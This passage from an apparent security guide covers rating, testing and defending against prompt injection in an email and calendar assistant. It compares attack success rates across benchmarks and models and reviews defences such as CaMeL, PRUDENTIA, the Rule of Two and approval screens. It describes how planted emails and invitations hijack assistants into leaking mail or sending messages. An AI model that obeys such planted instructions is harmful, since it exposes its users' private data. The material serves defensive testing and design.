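Privacy and security reviewers are likely to disagree about how long to keep logs. Some of the Copilot flaws stayed open for months, and a vendor that deleted its logs after 30 days could not search the whole period for victims. Keeping every retrieved email for a year would make that search possible, but it would also give attackers a second copy of the mail to steal. A workable compromise is to delete the email text early but keep a record for longer of which messages the assistant opened and what it did next. That record still shows who wrote to the user and when, so it needs a deletion date too.

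## How are the threats rated and tested?

A review of the briefing assistant will turn up more threats than the team can deal with before launch, from a stranger's email that gets the assistant to empty the mailbox to a draft addressed to the wrong Daniel. The team rates the threats to decide which to deal with first. It then tests attacks on the actual product to measure how often they work, which it can't determine by discussion.

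### A method from the car industry

*Invitation Is All You Need!*, the study of calendar attacks on Google's Gemini, rates each of its attacks with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for the automotive industry. The method scores each threat for impact and likelihood, then combines the scores in a matrix.

Impact has four factors (financial, operational, safety and privacy), and the worst one sets the score. Financial harm is minor below $100 and critical above $10,000. For privacy, leaking a user's meetings is severe. Leaking their emails or passwords is critical, which makes the overall impact critical even if nobody loses money.

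Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. A higher score means an easier attack.

| Factor | What scores 3 | What scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Restricted tools, such as commercial spyware |
| Expertise | Little knowledge of computers | A group of data scientists |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | How the assistant is implemented |
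| Preparation time | Less than a day | Up to a year |
| User interaction | None | Extensive, such as typing in personal details |

The matrix then gives the rating:

| Average likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 to 3) | Low | Medium | High | Very High | Critical |
| Likely (1.8 to 2.4) | Low | Medium | High | High | Very High |
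| Moderately likely (1.2 to 1.8) | Very Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6 to 1.2) | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely (below 0.6) | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

The researchers designed these scales for a private individual. A company would need to revise them, since a single leaked contract could cost it far more than $10,000. The scales also ignore harm to the people who write to the user, and they ignore the number of victims, although the researchers note that an attacker can reach more people by sending more invitations.

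### Some ratings worked through

In the study, an invitation that extracts the titles of a user's meetings requires only a laptop (3) and the skills of a computing graduate (2). The attacker can send it at any time (3), has to know the user's email address (2) and needs less than a day to prepare (3). The user then has to ask about their meetings, which people often do (2). These scores average 2.5, which counts as very likely. Leaking meeting titles is a severe privacy harm, so the threat's rating in the matrix is Very High.

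The next table shows variations on this example, with the scores in the same order as the factors above. The first and fifth rows use the study's scores, and the other rows use illustrative ones.

| Threat | Scores | Average | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar theft | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.5 | Severe | Very High |
| The same theft, made harder | 3, 1, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.67 | Severe | High |
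| The original theft, but only non-sensitive details leak | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.5 | Minor | Medium |
| A theft that requires inside knowledge of the product but is otherwise effortless | 3, 3, 3, 0, 3, 3 | 2.5 | Severe | Very High |
| Calendar theft with the study's proposed defences in place | 1, 1, 3, 0, 0, 2 | 1.17 | Severe | Medium |
| The same, with one factor a point easier | 1, 1, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.33 | Severe | High |

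In the second row, the attacker needs an AI specialist, up to a month of preparation and a lot of help from the user, but the threat still rates High. Reducing the impact lowers the rating further. If the assistant could read only details that the team judged non-sensitive, the original easy attack would rate Medium. This is partly because the researchers' matrix rates severe harm as High in both the "likely" and "moderately likely" bands. Reducing the impact is also more practical because attacks become easier as people share techniques, but an assistant cannot leak data it never had.

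The fourth row shows a flaw in averaging. An attacker who cannot get the inside knowledge cannot attack, but five easy factors outweigh that obstacle. The threat is therefore rated "very likely", with the same average as an invitation that almost any computing graduate could send.

Using only the lowest score would underrate some common threats. The study gives phishing a 0 for user interaction because the victim has to hand over their details, yet people do that every day. A team can keep the average, write the lowest score next to it and ask the reviewers to explain any 0. If a threat scores 0 because the attacker lacks some knowledge, the reviewers would then have to say who could obtain it, which might include a former employee.

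### How far the ratings can be trusted

The study's main result is that 73% of the threats pose a High to Critical risk, and that defences would reduce the risk to between Very Low and Medium. The researchers scored all the risks themselves, both before and after the defences.

The paper's own counts give a slightly different figure of 71%, or ten of 14 threats, with four listed as Critical, two as Very High and four as High. It may have counted the video-streaming attack twice, because it demonstrates the attack through both an invitation and an email. That would give 11 of 15, or 73%. It also describes disinformation as very likely with a minor impact, which the matrix rates Medium, but lists it as Low. These errors barely affect the conclusion, but they are easy to make, and a second person scoring the same threats would probably catch them.

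The lower ratings after mitigation are much less certain. They describe the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once defences are in place. The researchers proposed these defences themselves and did not measure attacks on an assistant that had them. Instead, they estimated that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, an AI expert, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months. This gives an average of 1.17, only just below the 1.2 threshold between "unlikely" and "moderately likely".

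If the preparation took less than a month, the average would be 1.33, and all six threats that the study reduces to Medium, including the theft of emails, would return to High. A team that relies on a lower rating to approve a launch should check whether a one-point change in any factor would raise it.

Google deployed a different set of defences after the study, so later events don't test this estimate directly. However, Miggo's calendar attack of January 2026 still got past Google's classifier, which is a reason to treat the estimate with caution.

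None of the six factors measures how often the model follows an attacker's instructions, so that rate has to come from testing. An easy attack would get the same likelihood score whether it worked every time or once in a thousand attempts.

### Automated red teaming

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Google has automated this for its email-agent scenario, testing each malicious email against many different conversations. To score well, the email has to extract whatever private detail the conversation contains.

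Google uses three methods to improve the emails automatically. In two of them, the target system reports how likely the attack was to succeed, and the attacking program keeps the changes that raise this probability. In the third, the attacker sees only the target's text output, which is closer to what an outsider would see. Google makes the attacks as strong as it can because a weak attack reveals little about how vulnerable a system is. Its article describes the methods but gives no success rates.

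The test counts an attack as successful only if it results in a sent email, so a version of the briefing assistant that leaked the same details through an image address would pass. A team that copies the method therefore needs a separate success condition for each of the seven ways data can leave the product, and for harms such as a deleted meeting or a false summary.

Automated attacks also tend to be repetitive. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools against a small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested it against three attacks that were not in its training.

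The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. At worst, attackers succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. These rates are higher than an average user would face, because the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks had already broken the unprotected model. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried, and they attribute it at least partly to tools that find one trick and then reword it thousands of times.

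A vendor that says it tested against thousands of attacks may have tested only a handful of different ones. It is more useful to know how many techniques the attacks covered and which data sources they came through.

### What benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks and attacks for comparing systems. AgentDojo, a widely used example, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in areas such as email, banking and travel booking. Another, LLMail-Inject, came from a public challenge run by Microsoft, in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attacks.

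*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) breaks the results of the LLMail-Inject challenge into stages. In the first phase, participants made 370,724 submissions. The assistant retrieved 97.74% of them, 50.62% got past the defences, 11.11% caused a tool call and 0.814% achieved everything the attacker wanted. In the second phase, the full success rate fell to 0.337% of 90,916 submissions. Despite these low rates, about 3,300 attacks fully succeeded across the two phases.

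A team learns more from the stage at which an attack fails than from the final success rate. If the model wrote the wrong address, a slightly better attempt may succeed, but rewording the email won't help the attacker if the code blocks messages to unknown addresses.

Detectors trained on old attacks do poorly on new ones. Hashmi and colleagues trained detectors on the first phase and tested them on the second, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding attacks without raising false alarms. A detector that predicted which emails would cause a tool call scored 0.077 on this test, compared with 0.527 when the researchers mixed the data randomly. A random split lets a detector learn the habits of one group of attackers, but after launch it will face attackers who have changed their methods.

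*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that classified LLMail-Inject messages with more than 93% accuracy and raised false alarms on under 3% of the clean ones. A team should read these scores knowing that the attacks were fixed, so nobody could revise one after seeing what the detector caught. The method also compares each message with a clean version of the same message, which a mail assistant would not have for a new email.

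*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of fixed and adaptive tests. It presents a defence that adjusts a model's internal signals while the model reads retrieved text. Russinovich replayed attacks that had succeeded in the LLMail-Inject challenge, and none of 2,052 attempts worked. An attacker who could adapt to the defence still succeeded 17.5% of the time on one model and 18.8% on another, compared with 67% and 73% with no defence. A competing filter gave almost no protection against the same attacker.

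Adaptive attackers have defeated a range of defences that had passed fixed tests.

Benchmarks can also be large without being varied. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the attack waits for a condition or tries to change the assistant's memory. Most covered only a small part of the possible range, and even together they left 13% of the paired combinations untested. When the researchers altered 40 AgentDojo cases to fill some of the gaps, they found successful attacks that the originals had missed.

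If the briefing assistant gains a memory, its tests will need to include delayed attacks. A benchmark built for single-turn summaries would not include them, no matter how many cases it had.

### Results from 2026

Developers now publish some of these measurements in system cards, the documents that report how they tested a model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives the number of attempts for each test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a separate public competition in which 464 participants, making an average of about 590 attempts each, found successful attacks against all 13 models.

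The table lists what the attacker was allowed to do in each test. The Opus 5 results come from a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting.

| Test and model | Could the attacker adapt? | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant | Yes, people could revise their attacks | 272,000 across all 13 models | 0.5% of attempts |
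| Dziemian and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant | Yes | Same total | 8.5% of attempts |
| Anthropic, set of 1,130 attacks: Opus 5 | No | 1, then 15 | 0.2%, then 2.0% |
| Anthropic, same set: GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 1, then 15 | 3.1%, then 20.0% |
| Anthropic, coding: Opus 5 | Partly, a tool tuned its attacks on earlier models | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic, operating a computer: Opus 5 | Yes, the tool tuned its attacks on the test cases | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
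| Anthropic, web browsing: Opus 5 | Yes, with attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios |

These rates are for Opus 5 without additional safeguards. With safeguards that inspect incoming text, the coding attacks succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios. In the browser test, a second safeguard also checked the model's actions, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but it is still consistent with a weakness in about 2% of similar scenarios.

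Anthropic has an interest in the outcome of the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is more credible because the attacks came from work with the security company Gray Swan and several other organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic tested other companies' models under different conditions, through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Any such safeguards would favour the competitors.

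The results depend heavily on the setting. In the coding test, 0.45% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, a slightly lower rate than for Opus 5. In the browser test, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for the older Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% over 200 attempts.

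None of the three settings in Anthropic's own adaptive tests is an assistant that reads mail, calendars and shared files. A team building such an assistant can use a system card to choose between models, but it still has to test its own product.

The same model can also get different results on different tests. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. In another Gray Swan test, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls*, which describes the attacks used as very strong.

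A percentage score for a defense is almost meaningless without a description of the attacker, including how many attempts they had and whether they could adapt. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes the 97.13% figure to OpenAI. If it means that 2.87% of single attempts succeed, an attacker who made 15 independent attempts would have about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once. If the figure already allows for many attempts by an attacker who can adapt, the result is far better.

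Public tests are becoming more frequent and more realistic. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan ran its competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents, which include the software around the model. The bounty's results should be more useful to a product team than tests of a model alone.

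### Why a 1% success rate can mislead

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. The reason is that an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each malicious message independently has a 1% chance of succeeding (p = 0.01), the chance that at least one of 100 messages succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 messages, which cost almost nothing to send, it is about 95%.

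Real attempts, however, are seldom independent. In the test of Opus 4.5 reported by The Decoder, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would have been about 38% and 99%. In some scenarios almost every attack fails, while in others one soon succeeds.

Anthropic's coding test shows the same clustering. If successes had been spread evenly, an attacker with a 0.56% success rate over 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but only 13 broke. The clustering is more extreme in the computer-use test, where all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one scenario. About one attempt in 13 worked there and none worked in the other 13 scenarios, so the 0.54% average is far from the rate in the scenario that broke and overstates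 the rate in the rest. A team should therefore report the share of scenarios broken as well as the share of successful attempts, and look closely at the scenarios that broke.

Successful attacks can cluster, which helps an attacker who has found an email that works. They can send it to every user of the product, and it may work on most of them because their assistants all run the same model with the same standing instructions. If 10,000 users each received one malicious email and 1% of the emails succeeded, there would be about 100 victims. These might be unrelated people attacked on different days, or people with a common type of mailbox who were all caught by the same email.

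Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. This is a fair point about an agent that a company runs privately, but it is weaker for a product that anyone can sign up for. An attacker can open an account, send malicious emails to their own mailbox until one works, and only then send it to the victim.

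### Testing the briefing assistant

The team can run two kinds of attack test before launch. A fixed set of attacks, covering mail, invitations and shared files, takes little enough effort to run on every new version and will show whether a change has reopened an old weakness. An adaptive test takes more effort and needs a stated limit, for example 200 attempts per scenario, by people or programs that can see how the assistant responds. The team should run both whenever it changes the model, since the browser results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 show that two models from one developer can perform very differently.

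The tests also need ordinary mail. Hashmi and colleagues found that one detector flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless texts containing suspicious words. Training it on similar harmless examples reduced the rate to 0.6%. For the briefing assistant, one such text would be a customer's email saying "please ignore my previous message".

An assistant can look secure because it has stopped working. In the experiment that Help Net Security describes, one agent sat behind a filter that discarded any document it flagged. Under attack, the filter blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' own method did, but the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks. Russinovich rejects any defence that achieves a low attack success rate by making the model refuse to act. The team can guard against this problem by publishing both the attack success rate and the share of real briefings that the assistant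 completed correctly for every test.

In one useful test, the testers skip persuading the model and assume that an attack has worked. They replace the model's output with the tool call an attacker would want, and record what the rest of the system allows. They might try to send a contract to an unknown address, load an image from an outside server or create a forwarding rule. An action that the code blocks will stay blocked however the attacker words the email and whichever model the product uses later. If the code allows the action, the only protection left is the model's ability to resist the attack, and the team has to decide whether to accept its success rate or change the design.

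## Which design decisions should the review force?

Each defence for the briefing assistant either makes it less likely that a stranger's text will take control of the model or limits what the assistant can do once that has happened. The review should establish which of these each defence does, because a defence that stops 99% of attacks still leaves the team to decide what the other 1% can do. Natanzi and Tang similarly distinguish the robustness of a model from deterministic controls, restrictions that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs.

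### Making a hijack less likely

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. *SecPO* (2026) reports that such training made strong attacks much less successful, including kinds the model had not seen before. The trained model also completed 43 of 60 ordinary tasks on one benchmark, the same number as the untrained version. But training tends to fail on attacks that differ from its examples. When Chang and colleagues wrote new test cases to fill gaps in existing benchmarks, attacks on SecAlign, another specially trained model, succeeded 17.5% of the time, no less often than with no defence.

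An injection classifier reads each item before the assistant does and flags or removes anything that looks like an attack. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AttriGuard* that suspicious text is the wrong thing to look for, because the harm comes from what the assistant does and an attacker can always reword the text. They tested defences against an adaptive attacker who had full knowledge of each one and many attempts. Defences that had done well against fixed attacks let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of these attacks. Their own method reruns the assistant with the commands in retrieved text toned down, and blocks any action the assistant no longer takes. It let through 6.6% on Gemini 2.5. A real outsider would know less than this attacker, so the figures are stress-test results and don't forecast losses.

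*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical argument against relying on filters alone. It proves that, under its assumptions, a filter that rewrites text before the model reads it cannot simultaneously treat similar inputs similarly, leave harmless inputs usable and make every output safe. The proof does not cover changes to the model's training or to the design of the system around it.

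Another approach is to mark retrieved text as data rather than instructions, using special delimiters or encoding, but the model can disregard the marking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks had a 100% success rate against a combination of two methods for training models to respect such distinctions.

These defences are still worth having because some of them block some attacks without making the assistant much less useful. In the test by Chang and colleagues, a detector called PromptArmor cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5% while the assistant kept 90% of its utility, a measure of how well it completes users' tasks. Another detector brought the attack success rate to the same level but left only 40% utility.

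### Limiting the damage

Designers should judge these limits by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools, as David C recommends in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

Narrow permissions are the simplest limit. If the connector can read only the past day's mail, the mail service will reject a request for last year's contracts however the model phrases it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends read-only access where possible. The available permissions may be too broad to set such limits. If a mail service offers only a single permission for the whole mailbox, for example, the team has to write its own code between the model and the mailbox to enforce the one-day limit.

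Blocking outbound channels means using code to remove remote images and links from the assistant's output, or to refuse contact with unknown servers. It usually fails when data leaves by a route that nobody listed. In the ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, data left through a generated document and a code sandbox as well as an image.

Code can also check each tool call against a rule, such as one that allows replies only to people already on the thread. Such rules fail when an action is permitted in general but wrong for the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and finds that a software subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to renew a contract. OpenAI recommends limiting authority to the task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

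A limit on actions does not protect data that the assistant has already read. OpenAI makes this point about an agent that reads customer records and drafts messages. Even if sending a message requires approval, the agent has already read the records, and the data may still leave by another permitted path. The team therefore needs limits on both reading and sending.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

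CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a group chat and tell him a meeting is at 3pm.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program. The program reads the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message. The model writes all of this before anyone has opened the chat.
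2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and stores them in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. A quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. This model has no tools, so it cannot send anything itself.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to the address showing where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, after the older idea behind Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.
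5. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that sees the requested action, its arguments and their records. If the policy demands a trusted recipient, it refuses the call, because anyone in the chat could have planted the address.

An attacker who controls a chat message can only change a value that the program uses, such as Bob's address, and cannot add a step. Changing a value may still be enough to do harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a fixed plan without these records on the data, in which the hijacked quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the plan then sends it. With the records, the policy can block that reply.

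The records must also cover decisions, because a decision can reveal a private fact even when no private text is copied. Suppose a program sends one message if the quarantined model answers yes and a different one if it answers no. An attacker could make that answer depend on a private fact and learn the fact from which message arrives. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) notes that systems that track data in this way often relax their guarantee to stay usable, and says that reviewers should examine exactly where the systems do this.

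### The cost in completed tasks

In an independent test by He and colleagues, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but utility fell by about 20% and the system used around five times as many tokens. CaMeL lost much more utility on the new cases by Chang and colleagues, where it had 27.5% utility. Attacks there succeeded in one case in 40 against CaMeL and three in 40 against PromptArmor. That difference is too small to show much about which system is safer, but the difference in utility between them is very large.

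Part of the loss comes from tasks whose next step depends on what the assistant reads. If a user says "do the things on the list Priya sent", the privileged model cannot write the program without seeing the list. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents will often need to change their plans in response to what they find, and that doing this securely is an open problem. Developers must also document the format of each tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes code to handle that output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a modest, one-time job.

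Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers usually measure the usefulness an agent loses to such defences. They accept that earlier designs of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark. But those tests required the secure agent to work without human help, and compared it with an undefended agent that could take any action. In a real product, the undefended agent would have to ask for approval before every consequential action. A fairer comparison would count the tasks each agent can finish without asking.

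### PRUDENTIA and other successors

The best-supported successor from 2026 is PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built on an earlier system called FIDES. Both systems label every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and record who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read the result:

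readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the user and customer A may read one thread, and the user and customer B may read another. Only the user may read a draft that draws on both. A rule that every recipient must be an authorised reader would stop the assistant from sending the draft to either customer. The rule would catch both an attack and the honest mistake of quoting one customer's discount to another. PRUDENTIA's policy is looser because it also allows a send if the decision to send came from a trusted context. A team that wants to catch the discount mistake would have to apply the stricter rule.

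PRUDENTIA's main change is to give the planning model the labels and rules. In FIDES, the planner receives no information about a rule until an action breaks it, whereas in PRUDENTIA it can plan actions that comply. For example, it can keep a stranger's email hidden in a variable and open it only if the task requires it. Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model and counted the tasks each completed without human intervention.

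| Agent | Tasks completed without human approval |
|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels only | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) when people could approve actions, but it needed about half as many approvals. No attack succeeded in these tests, partly because the researchers assumed that a person would always reject a harmful request, an assumption that experiments with real people give good reason to doubt.

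PRUDENTIA does not settle what to do about memory. Girrens and Wang (2026) address this in *SPA* by storing each result with its label and showing later planners only a description of the result. Their design reduced the attack success rate to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. But enforcing the labels lowered utility on ordinary AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require acting on information from outsiders, such as the account number on an invoice the user wants to pay.

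The briefing assistant should lose less capability than these benchmarks suggest, because its main task is the same every morning and doesn't need a model to plan it. Ordinary code can fetch the mail, events and files in a fixed order and pass each item to a separate model call that has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the map-reduce pattern. If code then combines the summaries without a second model, a malicious email can distort its own entry but not the others. However, the assistant can no longer connect a customer's email with a related contract, which some users will miss.

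### Applying the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a team can use before choosing an architecture. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously, and needs at least human approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but is broader, because property C also covers changes that may not leak data, such as deleting a file.

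The briefing assistant as first proposed reads untrusted text (A), has access to private data (B), and can change data or communicate externally (C), so the team has to remove one of the three. Without B, the assistant couldn't read the user's mail, which it needs to do its job. Removing A would mean reading mail only from trusted senders. That would exclude new customers, and a trusted colleague could still forward a stranger's text. Removing C is the practical choice. The morning session can then read everything it needs but cannot send or delete anything, or load external content.

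Meta allows one version of Email-Bot, its example of a similar product, to send mail to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues object to the exception for trusted recipients because a hijacked assistant could email the user's coworker and ask them to approve a payment or ignore a security alert, without any data leaving the company. Their objection is sound, so messages to coworkers should also need approval.

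The rule allows an agent to start over in a new session with an empty context. For the briefing assistant, anything carried over from an earlier session has to count as part of the new one. If the morning session saves a summary of a stranger's email and the afternoon session reads it before sending a reply, the afternoon session also has property A. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent false statements in the assistant's answers, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

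### What an approval screen has to show

Asking the user for approval is already the standard way to handle risky actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval steps in 15 production systems. These steps work only if the user can tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and the request may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

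*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the approval screen gives the user no reason to refuse.

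The researchers tested four versions of the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last two versions contained the same facts, but one listed events in the order they happened and the other stated their combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from the full invoice records.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
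|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly made better decisions when they had more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, because the adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 percentage points and its 95% interval included zero. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

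For the briefing assistant, the screen should quote the user's own instruction and show the full message, every recipient and any attachment. It should also show where the content came from, such as "this paragraph uses the salary file shared by Dana". Code has to supply these details, because a hijacked model could describe its own action falsely. If anything changes after the user approves, the approval should lapse. Code should also remove invisible characters, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker can use them to hide data in a reply that looks normal. They add that reviewing a message by voice is much harder than on a desktop, which is a reason to leave sending out of a voice version.

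Approval requests become less useful as they become more frequent. Kolluri and colleagues describe confirmation fatigue, in which people stop considering prompts because they see so many. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes the same problem in programming tools, where a user may skim a long list of changes and approve them all, including a malicious one. At 33 seconds each, 20 careful approvals a day would take 11 minutes, and most users of a time-saving product won't spend that long on them.

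The approval study probably understates this problem. Its sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A real user might approve several hundred legitimate replies before seeing a malicious one. But people may take more care with their own mailbox than volunteers took with an invented one.

People get fewer approval requests if code decides the clear cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests that code should always block some dangerous actions, always allow low-risk ones, and send only the rest to a person. The decision depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists external emails, deletions and changes to permissions among the actions that need explicit approval.

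PRUDENTIA reduces the number of approval requests by letting the user endorse a source once. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email and the assistant can complete all ten without asking again. This avoids nine interruptions but gives the email's author the user's authority for the rest of that task. The user should therefore see exactly the text the model will read, including any part the mail program would normally hide.

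### The dispute over acceptable risk

Willison advises against ever combining private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel. His best evidence is the record of failed attempts to make the combination safe, in which he includes Copilot because EchoLeak got past each of its protections. A product that lacks any one of the three conditions is not exposed to this kind of theft, so its developers don't have to predict the next attack. Following his advice means not building some useful products in their obvious form, including the full version of the briefing assistant.

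Google, Microsoft and OpenAI ship assistants with several layers of defence and accept some residual risk. According to Huang and colleagues, Microsoft's security response team recommends isolating untrusted inputs, blocking outbound traffic with deterministic controls and adding further layers behind these. Google's command-line assistant, Gemini CLI, combines cleaned inputs, confirmation of commands and limits on chains of actions. OpenAI tells companies to assume that retrieved content is untrusted and to stop it from authorising consequential actions by itself. It also tells them to assess the "effective blast radius", the harm that is still possible with the controls in place.

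The best argument for layered defences is that an attacker has to get past every layer, and users get a valuable product now. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through. But an attacker can revise an email until it passes all three, and layers that look for the same signs will miss the same attacks. Natanzi and Tang observe that separate defences rarely combine as well as their designers hope. The argument is stronger when the layers work differently, for example when a classifier is followed by code that removes every outside link.

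The architectural school, which includes CaMeL and FIDES, would give up some functions to get a guarantee that does not depend on the model's judgement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hold that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They expect a mail and calendar assistant to lose little functionality, because strangers' messages should seldom determine which actions it takes. The guarantee holds however an attacker rewords the email, but it covers only what the policies cover and does not stop a false summary. Measured losses such as SPA's suggest that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are too optimistic about tasks that depend on outside information.

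The NCSC's position rules out waiting for a complete fix for prompt injection. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency as saying that these attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. The Record quotes David C as saying that no product or appliance can fully mitigate the risk, so organisations have to manage it through design, build and operation. In some cases that may mean using these systems for less. All three camps can accept this, but they disagree about how much harm to allow when a defence fails.

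A product team can choose differently for each function. The morning briefing doesn't need to contact an outside server, so the team can follow Willison's advice there with little loss of function. Sending replies is harder to make safe, because a useful reply often combines a stranger's question with private information. No defence described here makes that safe without either losing function or relying on a person, and a team that offers it accepts a risk on its users' behalf.

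### Release criteria for the briefing assistant

The first release can include the morning briefing and simple drafts. The table gives one defensible set of decisions, and a team with different users might reasonably make some of them differently.

| Function | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Morning briefing | Ships | Read-only access to one day's mail, the day's events and recent files. Each item goes to a separate model call with no tools |
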